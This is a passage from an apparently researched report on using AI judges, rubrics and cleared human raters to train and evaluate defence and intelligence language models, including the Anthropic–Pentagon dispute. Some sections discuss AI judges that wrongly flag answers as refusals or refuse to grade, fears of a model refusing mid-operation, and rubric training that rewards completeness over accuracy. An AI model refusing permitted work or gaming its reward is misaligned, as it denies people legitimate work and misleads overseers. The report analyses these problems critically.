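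Agreement fell to 63% when Lee and colleagues used the smallest of three judge models. An agency whose enclave runs only a small or old model might therefore get much worse labels than published results suggest. They also found that mixing human and AI labels was no better than using human labels alone, though they tried few ways of combining them. For high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, they recommend treating carefully trained human experts as the gold standard.

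### Physicians' rubrics and a model judge

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first used model judges in place of crowdworkers to supply preferences cheaply. Developers now also use the judges to test models and, more recently, to score answers against rubrics during training, which extends reinforcement learning to tasks whose answers software can't verify.

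With rubrics, experts spend their time writing criteria for an AI judge instead of rating each assessment themselves. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, replacing model-written criteria with expert ones made judges about 27% more accurate. If a specialist needs an hour to write the criteria for one file, the 28 specialists in the example could write 112 rubrics a week in their spare hours. The judge could apply each rubric to any number of assessments, including those from the next supplier's model.

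HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, is the best-studied example. A group of 262 physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 conversations, and GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets each one. To test GPT-4.1's grading, physicians also graded answers against 34 criteria shared by many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed their 60,896 grades. The physicians, usually two per case, disagreed on 22.5% of cases. GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another.

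The judge scored 0.709 on this test in macro F1, which averages how well it identifies the criteria physicians marked as met and those they marked as not met. A perfect judge would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample and got 0.707. In a smaller check on 52 cases, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports 0.667 to 0.674 for its judges and 0.728 for physicians compared with each other. Model judges therefore come close to physicians on this task, but may be slightly worse.

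These tests cover only the 34 general criteria, but most of the criteria that decide a HealthBench score are specific to one conversation. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, which used HealthBench to grade Google's AI summaries of medical information, 85% of the criteria were specific. Judges might do better on specific criteria, which leave less to interpretation, but we can't tell from the 60,896 grades.

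Borgohain and Mariathas also found that a physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in grades. This share approximates the within-rater correlation, which was a guess in the earlier calculations. At 0.024, the 30,000 labels from 28 specialists would be equivalent to about 1,120 independent ones, compared with 550 at the guess of 0.05. Personal taste probably affects judgments on yes-or-no criteria less than choices between two summaries, so 0.024 may apply only to rubric work.

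The odds that physicians disagreed were about two and a half times as high when a conversation was ambiguous or lacked context as when it was clear. Real medical uncertainty had no such effect. Giving raters and the judge the whole missile file instead of an extract might therefore reduce disagreement, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement among the physicians.

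The choice of judge affects scores even when the rubric stays the same. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than a judge adjusted to match physicians, and this held for every model. The two judges ranked the models in broadly the same order, with some differences. A judge is therefore more reliable for choosing between models than for deciding whether one meets a fixed standard.

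Business decisions are probably closer to intelligence assessments, because they often have no single right answer. *EuroExec* (2026) had human experts evaluate models on open-ended executive decisions and concluded that human evaluation was the best method for such tasks. The one AI judge it tested showed biases already known from other research. The paper also notes that, with human evaluation, nobody can fairly add a new model to the comparison once the original experts are unavailable. An agency that loses three of its 28 specialists to retirement would have the same problem.

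### Errors that the rubric missed

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still miss a dangerous mistake. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) took answers from OpenAI's o3 model and had another model insert one medical error into each, such as a dose a hundred times too high, leaving the rest unchanged. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, checked 117 altered answers. In about 80% of their reviews, the reviewers found that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

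Most often, the original and altered answers got the same HealthBench score. If each tie counts as half a win, the original won 60% of the time, where chance would be 50%. On HealthBench Professional, a newer test based on clinicians' own questions, the result was close to 50%. That test has about two criteria per question, compared with 11 in HealthBench.

Rubrics worked best when a criterion stated the specific fact that an error had altered. They were poor at catching wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, even though clinicians agreed that these errors were serious. In an intelligence assessment, if a specialist writes the criterion "counts six launchers", the rubric will catch a model that counts eight, but it may miss an invented radar site that no criterion mentions.

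Training could make this worse, because it doesn't correct errors that don't affect the main model's reward. Farrow and colleagues cite another study in which training on rubric scores made answers more complete but less factual.

In a separate experiment with three judges, Farrow and colleagues found large differences between the judges when the rubric was general and smaller ones when it was specific. An agency limited to a weaker judge in its enclave could therefore partly compensate with more detailed rubrics, though these would take more of specialists' time.

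### When the judge lacks a secret fact

Commercial AI judges are trained mostly on public text. If a missile's real range is secret and longer than the published figure, a judge may mark a model's assessment as wrong for giving the real range.

Farrow and colleagues found something similar when they added a criterion against invented evidence. The judge caught 91% of the fabrications but also flagged many real studies, particularly those published after its training ended. A commercial judge is likely to make the same mistake with classified facts, which are also missing from its training data.

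The specialist can put the secret figure in the rubric, which lets the judge check it but makes the rubric classified. Alternatively, the judge can search the agency's library. Farrow and colleagues tried this with public sources on 380 pairs of answers that the rubric had scored as ties. Their system split each answer into claims and searched for evidence on each. It caught about 78% of the inserted errors, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. The researchers did not establish how many of those flagged claims were wrong.

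In an enclave, a specialist would have to examine these flags. If an assessment takes four minutes to fact-check and the software clears 45% of assessments, the specialist saves less than half the checking time and still misses about a fifth of the errors. A good classified library might give better results, but only if the judge is allowed to search all the relevant compartments.

### National-security experts and models in a wargame

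Choices about force are harder to check than facts, and the closest evidence on them is a wargame in which experts and language models faced the same crisis. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 people with backgrounds in intelligence, the military, government or academia. Some presumably held clearances, but the study does not report how many.

The participants formed 48 teams and advised the US president on a fictional standoff near Taiwan between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats. In the first move, they recommended a response and set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, after the weapon had misfired and killed militia members, they responded to China's reaction. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the same material, asked each to simulate teams of players, and ran 80 games in each configuration.

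GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. "About as often" means the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and with only 48 human teams they could have missed moderate differences. The count also gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, but it was more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels.

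All three models recommended "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did. After the misfire, they were also more likely to recommend increasing defence production. Human teams that began with a de-escalatory action turned to aggressive ones in the second move 65% of the time. The rate was 73% for GPT-4, not distinguishable from the human rate, and about 85% for the other two models. Because the models differed from one another as well as from the experts, an agency that switched from one AI judge to another might unintentionally change its policy on escalation.

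The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the instructions required a discussion. Describing the whole team as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change its actions. These results suggest that giving one model 28 different biographies may not be an adequate substitute for a varied panel of raters.

The models are now at least two years old, and newer ones may play a role better. The experiment also had them choose actions, whereas a judge compares finished answers, and a model might identify good advice that it would not have given. Lamparth and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning on classified military data would remove the differences, because fine-tuning makes some choices more likely without guaranteeing any. Until someone repeats the experiment with current models as judges, agencies have little basis for using AI feedback to decide what a model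 should recommend about the use of force.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Some of a judge's errors matter less if people measure them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a method for combining a large set of machine predictions with a small set of trusted labels. For an average, the formula is:

corrected average = AI average on the large set + average of (human label − AI label) on a shared sample

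Suppose an agency wants to know how often a new model's assessments are better than the old model's. The judge compares 20,000 pairs and picks the new model in 58% of them. Specialists and the judge then both compare another 200 pairs, chosen at random from the same source. On these 200, the specialists pick the new model 49% of the time and the judge picks it 56%. The specialists' figure is 7 points lower, so the corrected estimate is 58 − 7 = 51%, which puts the new model only slightly ahead.

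The accuracy of the result depends on this variance:

variance = (variance of the human−AI gap ÷ number of human labels) + (variance of AI labels ÷ number of AI labels)

We can see how much the AI labels add by coding "new model better" as 1 and "old model better" as 0. If the answers split evenly, each set of labels has a variance of 0.25. The gap between the human's label and the AI judge's is 0 when they agree and 1 or −1 when they don't. If the judge's mistakes are equally common in both directions, the variance of the gap equals the rate of disagreement.

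With 91% agreement, the variance is 0.09 ÷ 200 + 0.25 ÷ 20,000, or 0.00046, which reduces the margin of error from 6.9 percentage points to 4.2. Matching this with human labels alone would take 0.25 ÷ 0.00046, or about 540, labels. At ten minutes a pair, specialists would spend 33 hours on 200 labels instead of 90 hours on 540.

When the labels are balanced, the variance of the gap at 75% agreement is 0.25, the same as that of the human labels, so the judge adds nothing. Below 75%, the plain method is worse than ignoring the judge. This break-even point follows from the general condition in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026).

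Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this weakness by giving the AI labels a weight, λ:

tuned average = human average on the sample + λ × (AI average on the large set − AI average on the sample)

When λ is 1, the method is the same as the plain one, and when λ is 0, it ignores the judge. Software estimates the best weight from the data. In the balanced example, the best weight is about 0.8 at 91% agreement and 0.5 at 75%. The table shows how many human labels the 200 are equivalent to under each method when there are 20,000 AI labels.

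| Agreement between judge and human | Plain method | Tuned method |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 952 | 1,010 |
| 91% | 541 | 598 |
| 85% | 328 | 388 |
| 78% | 225 | 290 |
| 75% | 198 | 266 |
| 65% | 142 | 220 |

At the 78% agreement that Lee and colleagues found for summaries, the tuned method makes 200 human labels as informative as 290, a useful but modest gain. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the share of human labels saved is roughly the share of the variation in human labels that the judge explains. The paper found its formulas less dependable with fewer than 20 human labels, so a very small compartment can't rely on them.

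Once there are many AI labels, adding more hardly helps, and specialists' time remains the limiting factor. At 91% agreement, an unlimited number of AI labels would raise the plain method's value only from 541 to 556, while doubling the human labels to 400 would raise it to about 1,050.

Human disagreement also limits the gain. If two experts agree only 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, each is right about 85% of the time, so even a perfect judge would agree with a single expert on only about 85% of pairs. Having three specialists label each pair and taking the majority would raise this to 94%. Labeling 200 pairs this way would take 100 hours, which fits within the group's 112 spare hours a week.

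The correction is valid only if the shared sample is random and comes from the same source as the large set. The agency also has to keep the sample separate from any labels used to improve the judge or the rubric, and collect a new one when it changes models. The formulas treat labels as independent, so labels from a few colleagues who share habits would be worth less than the table suggests.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the tuned method to evaluating models. The method is less useful for training, because correcting an average does not show which individual labels are wrong. If the judge favours long assessments, the reward model will still learn that bias from the 20,000 pairs. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions newer work on training with many biased AI labels and a few good human ones. A simpler approach is to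 look for a pattern in the 200 disagreements, rewrite the rubric, and measure the gap again on a fresh sample.

### Whose values the labels carry

AI feedback replaces cleared raters' preferences with those of several other groups. The AI judge learned its tendencies from its developer's choices and from the people who rated its answers, most of them presumably civilians without clearances. The rubric adds the priorities of the people who wrote it. If a criterion requires "appropriate" caution, the judge's training largely determines what counts as appropriate.

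Lee and colleagues warn that a judge's biases can pass into its labels and that training may then amplify those biases. A single judge also applies the same biases to all 20,000 pairs, whereas different people's biases may partly cancel out.

Statistical correction then pulls the average towards the opinions of the people in the shared sample. In the earlier example of analysts and briefers, the right rate for the cautious summary was 55%, but analysts chose it 90% of the time. If the judge chooses it 70% of the time and all 200 human labels come from analysts, the corrected figure will be close to 90%, further from 55% than the judge's original figure. The method works as designed, but the error grows because the sample includes no briefers.

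Rubrics make some of these choices easier to see. If each criterion about the village is worth one point and each about speed is worth five, a reviewer can object to the weights before training starts. Those priorities would be much harder to find if they were spread across thousands of human comparisons.

### Judges that refuse, and judges that prefer their own style

A judge trained for civilian use may score an answer on its subject instead of its quality. EdgeRunner's judge, described earlier, marked complete answers to military questions as refusals. In training, an error like this would reward evasive answers, so an agency trying to reduce refusals could increase them.

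The judge may also refuse to grade. *ClinConsensus* counts a criterion as not met if the judge's output is missing or unreadable. That is a sensible precaution in a medical test, but on military material it would give low scores to the answers that made the judge refuse. *JHealthBench-L* instead excludes any judge with more than 1% unreadable outputs after ten attempts. An agency could also test candidate judges on pairs of responses to lawful questions, where one response answers and the other refuses, and reject any judge that often prefers the refusal.

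Models can also favour answers like their own. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites an experiment in which scores were too high when the same model wrote the rubric and did the scoring, but not when people wrote the rubric. As a precaution, when a model and its judge come from the same developer, *JHealthBench-L* also reports the model's rank under a second judge. The Pentagon's agreements of May 2026 cover several developers, so an agency may be able to use one company's model to compare two others, if all three are available on the right network.

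Longer answers can also skew automated judges' scores, so *InclusionMed* (2026) reports HealthBench Professional scores adjusted for length. A strict word limit on intelligence summaries would reduce this problem.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) criticises the common practice of treating a judge's output as the truth. It proposes estimating how often the judge wrongly passes or fails an answer, and allowing these rates to differ between types of output. For example, a judge might be reliable on satellite images but poor on intercepted calls, which a single overall agreement rate would hide.

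### Which tasks an agency could hand over

The case for AI feedback is strongest when the AI judge can find the answer in the file it is given and a specialist can state in advance what to check, and weakest when the answer depends on facts the judge doesn't have access to or on how much risk the agency should accept.

| Rating task | What a model judge could do | What cleared people would still do |
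|---|---|---|
| Format, order and length | Nearly all of it | Check a few results |
| Facts stated in the supplied file | Most of it, using specific criteria | Write the criteria and look for errors they missed |
| Comparing two suppliers' models | Label a large sample, if the judge comes from a third developer | Label about 200 random pairs for each new comparison |
| How much doubt to express | Sort out the clearly good and clearly bad answers | Decide borderline cases and compare forecasts with events |
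| Facts that are not in the file | Flag claims for checking | Check the claims |
| Use of force and acceptable risk | Check that an answer mentions the rules and the likely harm | Decide which recommendation is better |

These divisions are based mostly on civilian evidence, and no public study has compared a model judge with cleared raters on classified material. An agency could run that comparison itself by having three specialists and the judge label the same 200 pairs for each type of task. It would then give the judge only the types on which it agrees with each specialist about as often as the specialists agree with one another. Testing all six types in the table would take 600 hours, or a little over five weeks of the group's spare time.

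## Whom the raters should represent, and how a narrow pool can be corrected

Statistical correction pulls a model judge's ratings towards those of the people in the human sample, so someone has to decide whose ratings count as correct. A government model could learn from the institution's own practitioners, from the law and doctrine that bind them, or from the public they serve. The 28 naval specialists in the earlier example might represent practitioners well but the public badly.

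### Practitioners, the law or the public

The best argument for using practitioners as raters is that they use the model and recognise good work, often without being able to write down what makes it good. Giving them extra influence may be compatible with social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) apply the theory to AI training. They note that elections normally count every vote equally, but that a developer might reasonably give experienced raters more weight.

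The objection is that colleagues can share a blind spot, and the people harmed by their mistakes usually work elsewhere. Practitioners also disagree. In the earlier two-group example, analysts wanted the cautious summary and briefers wanted the blunt one, so an agency that wants its raters to represent practitioners still has to choose between the two groups.

The law is a useful standard because legislators and treaty negotiators have already settled many questions, mostly in texts that anyone can read. Raters then apply set rules, as examiners apply a marking scheme, so their own politics should matter less. ARMOR 2025 tests models in roughly this way. But the law leaves many choices open. Both naval summaries are lawful, and no statute sets how much doubt a report on two supply ships should express. Where the rules are unclear, the agency's own lawyers usually interpret them.

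Conitzer and colleagues suggest a design that could make this interpretation easier to inspect. Raters would justify each ranking by citing principles from a fixed list. The system would learn to apply each principle separately, then to weigh the principles against one another. An agency could put legal rules on the list, but people would still determine the weights.

The argument for having raters represent the public is that citizens pay for these models and live with the results, from surveillance at home to wars abroad. Conitzer and colleagues start from the "stakeholder population", meaning everyone the system affects. They add that a varied group is less likely to overlook something important, which is a reason to use one even for questions of fact.

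Most people can't judge a missile's readiness, though, and they aren't allowed to see the file. A national public also leaves out some of the people affected, such as the villagers 400 metres from the fictional missile site, who aren't citizens of the country considering the strike.

When a developer can't ask everyone, Conitzer and colleagues suggest using a representative sample, relying on elected representatives, or letting people delegate their say to others. Defenders of the present arrangement could argue that cleared staff are already the public's delegates because they answer to elected officials, though this argument would be stronger if the public could find out who they are and how they rate.

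### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about contract terms, not raters, but it raised the same question of who decides what a military model may do. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in the autumn of 2025 to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

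The Pentagon held that the military should make military decisions, within the law. Officials told Axios that arguing with a supplier over individual uses was unworkable (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*). According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call it in real time to get an exception. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also feared a model might refuse to work during an operation and leave troops at risk. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

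Anthropic replied that its restrictions reflected what it knew about its models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

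Michael also objected to what Claude had learned in training. According to The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*, he told CNBC that a "different policy preference" was built into the model through its constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it wants Claude to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world".

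The courts have split. In August, the California court ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, although the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel exclusion under a different statute. The majority concluded that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after deployment (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department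 of War*), and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

The Pentagon wanted the law to set the limits, with the department applying it. Anthropic wanted extra limits where it thought the law was out of date or the model unreliable. It justified them partly by the public's interests, though the public hadn't chosen Anthropic to represent it. If the appeals ruling stands, a developer can be excluded from defence contracts partly because of the values its model learned from raters and written principles.

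The Pentagon also has influence through testing. The California court found that the department and its cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before use, partly by comparing its behaviour with human responses. The people who write those responses therefore help set the standard the model is tested against, even if no cleared person rates Claude's training data.

### When a narrow pool is a fault

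The table compares three possible pools with the three aims.

| Pool | If the aim is practitioners' judgment | If the aim is law and doctrine | If the aim is the public's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 naval analysts from one office | Leaves out briefers and other users | Acceptable if they know the rules | Badly unrepresentative |
| Cleared analysts, briefers and lawyers from several agencies | Close to ideal | Close to ideal | Leaves out everyone who can't or won't get a clearance |
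| Random adults rating fictional files | Includes mostly the wrong people | Likely to make legal mistakes | Close to ideal |

An agency that wants its own analysts' judgment excludes everyone else on purpose, and reweighting the pool to match the census would make the model worse. Any cleared pool would need correction to represent the public's judgment. An agency can also have different aims for different parts of a task. Raters who count launchers need to be accurate but don't need to represent anyone, while the intended readers could decide how blunt a summary should be. The public has its strongest claim on questions such as how much risk to the village is acceptable, within legal limits.

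### What reweighting costs

Reweighting is the simplest correction. Survey researchers use it when their sample contains, say, too few young people. For a reward model, developers would multiply each comparison's loss by a weight, so that comparisons from an underrepresented group count for more.

Suppose a pool has 190 raters from group A and ten from group B, and the agency wants the groups to have equal influence. Each rater from group B then needs 19 times the weight of one from group A. The cost in precision follows from a standard formula:

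effective raters = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

With 190 people weighted 1 and ten weighted 19, the effective sample size is (190 × 1 + 10 × 19)² ÷ (190 × 1² + 10 × 19²) = 144,400 ÷ 3,800 = 38. The 200 people provide only as much precision as 38 equally weighted people, because ten of them carry half the total weight.

In the two-group example, 90% of group A and 20% of group B chose the cautious summary, so the right figure for equal shares was 55%. If each of the 200 raters judges that pair once, the unweighted pool gives about 86.5%, with a margin of error of five points. The reweighted pool gives 55% on average, with a margin of about 13 points. The reweighted estimate is better despite its wider margin, because the unweighted one is about 31.5 points too high. However, the reweighted figure moves by five points if a single rater from group B changes their mind.

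| Raters from group A | Raters from group B | Effective raters at equal influence |
|---|---|---|
| 190 | 10 | 38 |
| 380 | 10 | 39 |
| 190 | 20 | 72 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 26 | 2 | 7 |
| 26 | 12 | 33 |
| 190 | 0 | Impossible to calculate |

Doubling group A adds almost nothing to the effective number of raters, while adding ten people from group B nearly doubles it. The effective number also depends on how much influence each group is meant to have. If the agency wanted group B to have 20% of the influence instead of half, the original pool would have an effective size of about 136 raters.

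Reweighting can't represent a group with no raters, because there are no labels to weight. It also assumes that the raters from a small group are typical of it. A human-rights lawyer who applies for a clearance may think differently from one who never would, and giving the first more weight doesn't add the second's views. The software also needs each rater's group as an input.

### Choosing a jury

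A developer can instead predict how each rater would judge a new case and choose which raters' predicted judgments to count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) starts with a dataset labelled by people from different groups. The developer allocates seats on a jury to people with chosen characteristics. A model of each rater then predicts how that person would label a new item. The software repeatedly draws jurors to fill the seats, combines their predicted decisions into a verdict, and shows the developer how the jurors split.

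An agency could reserve six of the jury's 12 seats for briefers and six for analysts, then see how the verdict changes when four seats go to lawyers. This makes the choice of whom to represent explicit, whereas in ordinary training it depends on which raters happened to be available. The method was designed for classification, so the agency would have to adapt it to predict which of two summaries each juror prefers.

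If only ten briefers supplied labels, every jury is drawn from models of those ten, however many seats it has, and the predictions for a briefer who rated few items will be poor. Conitzer and colleagues describe a related method that predicts ratings from a person's characteristics and then averages the predictions over a representative sample of the stakeholders. This method could produce a rating for a type of person missing from the pool, but that rating would be extrapolated from other people's answers, and an agency couldn't check it without asking some of the missing people.

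### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to protect the group that a model serves worst. It groups raters by the choices they make and trains a reward model for each group. At every step of the later training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the main model in that group's favour. The developer has to choose the number of groups, but needs only a code number for each rater, not the rater's race, job or politics.

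The researchers first showed the problem by training a single reward model on two groups of users simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy for the first group rose only from 67% to 72%.

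They then compared the models tuned by each method with the original model. The figures are the percentages of comparisons the tuned model won, with GPT-4 judging by each group's preferences.

| Simulated group | MaxMin | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, larger group | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| Pair 1, smaller group | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Pair 2, larger group | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
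| Pair 2, smaller group | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Pair 3, larger group | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Pair 3, smaller group | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

MaxMin beat the 10-to-1 model by 10 to 15 points for the smaller groups and did no worse for the larger ones. However, the two groups seem to have been equally represented in the data MaxMin learned from, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. MaxMin's advantage in that column is eight points for one of the smaller groups and two or three for the others. The test used only 50 prompts, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

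The simulated groups were also unusually easy to separate. The software sorted every user correctly after four rounds, but real raters may differ by degrees. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated raters wanted cheerful film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and MaxMin produced reviews that were both cheerful and short. A summary can't be both cautious and blunt about the same phone call, so an agency should expect a compromise rather than a summary that satisfies both groups.

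MaxMin also ignores group size. If 26 of the 28 naval specialists agree and two don't, the rule protects the two as strongly as the 26. That is right if only those two understand the source, but wrong if they have misread the guide. MaxMin suits an agency that wants to avoid serving any legitimate group of users badly. If the agency's aim is to apply the law correctly, the rule could protect a legal mistake.

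### Keeping disagreement on record

All the corrections described so far need individual judgments, which developers often discard. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that many prominent projects reduce several ratings of a pair to a majority label. A 15-to-13 split among the naval specialists then looks the same as a unanimous vote. In the earlier experiment by Ali and colleagues, keeping every rating reduced toxicity more than using majority labels did.

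Storing individual scores also lets an agency choose a rule for combining them that is harder to manipulate. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of one rater who thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two who give it 6. The average is 5, but the first rater can pull it down to 4 by reporting 0. The median is 6 in both cases.

Recording the raters' disagreement doesn't settle it. An agency could have the model give both readings of the evidence, similar to the short list of representative views that Conitzer and colleagues suggest. It could also tune one version for analysts and another for commanders, though each would need its own testing.

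Even a well-balanced pool can produce an arbitrary result if the model writes many versions of the same answer. In the earlier example with three summaries, the blunt summary Y scored highest, averaging 70% against 60% for the cautious summary X. If the model had also produced three close paraphrases of Y, and raters were evenly split among the versions, Y's average would fall to 58% and X would win. Halpern and colleagues explain that exact copies are easy to merge but near-copies are harder to detect.

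### Recruiting, rotation and outside panels

If a group is missing from the rater pool, an agency has to bring in people from that group or find another way to hear from them. None of the agencies or suppliers discussed so far is publicly known to use the following measures for language-model raters, but they disclose so little about rating that some may use them.

If the raters are meant to represent practitioners, recruiting across agencies and specialisms would help most. If the 28 specialists are 26 analysts and two briefers, adding ten briefers raises the effective number of raters from seven to 33, while adding ten analysts leaves it below eight. At the earlier estimate of $158 an hour, ten briefers working four hours a week for 45 weeks would cost about $284,000. Secrecy is a larger obstacle than cost, because the compartment's owners have to admit ten more people and their employers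 have to release them.

Cleared lawyers could check that ratings follow the law. The armed forces already employ lawyers who advise commanders on targeting, so some suitable lawyers have clearances. If 500 of 10,000 pairs concern the use of force, one lawyer could review them in 83 hours for about $13,000. Human-rights specialists are harder to bring in. Many work for outside organisations, some aren't US citizens, and a critic who accepts a clearance also accepts limits on what they can say afterwards. An organisation that wanted to do classified work on its own premises would need a facility clearance, which took Anthropic 18 months of vetting to get.

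Rotating raters stops one group's habits from becoming the permanent standard, but it conflicts with need-to-know. Replacing seven of the 28 every six months would expose the compartment's secrets to another 28 people within two years, if that many qualified people exist. New raters may also apply the guide differently. Having outgoing and incoming raters judge the same pairs would reveal any difference, but would take more specialist time.

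An outside panel could represent the public without seeing any secrets. The agency would give sanitised cases, like the fictional missile file, to perhaps 100 people chosen to reflect the population, and ask them whether a false alarm is worse than a late warning, or how much danger to a village is acceptable. At the earlier estimate of 75 minutes a file, preparing 20 cases would take 25 hours of cleared staff time. The panel's answers could become criteria for cleared raters to apply to real cases. Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project cited by Conitzer and colleagues, is a civilian precedent in which people helped choose the principles for a model. However, panel members couldn't check whether the agency followed their advice on classified material.

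### Publishing statistics about raters

Outsiders can't tell whether a pool is narrow unless someone publishes figures on it. Useful figures would include the number of raters, their broad occupations, how many labels the busiest raters supplied, and how often different groups disagreed. Neither Anthropic nor Scale is known to publish any of this. Demographic totals for the intelligence workforce are already published, which suggests that aggregate figures can be released without endangering anyone.

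The agency could easily collect the figures if it already stores a few broad details with each rating, but small numbers can identify people or reveal the size of a compartment. Statistical offices usually omit small groups for this reason. If a pool contains only two briefers, though, omitting them hides the imbalance that outsiders need to know about.

An agency could instead publish the effective number of raters at its target shares, as a median across its projects. A median of seven from pools of about 28 would show a serious imbalance without revealing which compartment had it or who was missing. The agency would also have to publish the target shares, because the same pool can look balanced or badly skewed depending on whom it is supposed to represent. Congressional committees with the right clearances could receive the figures for each project.
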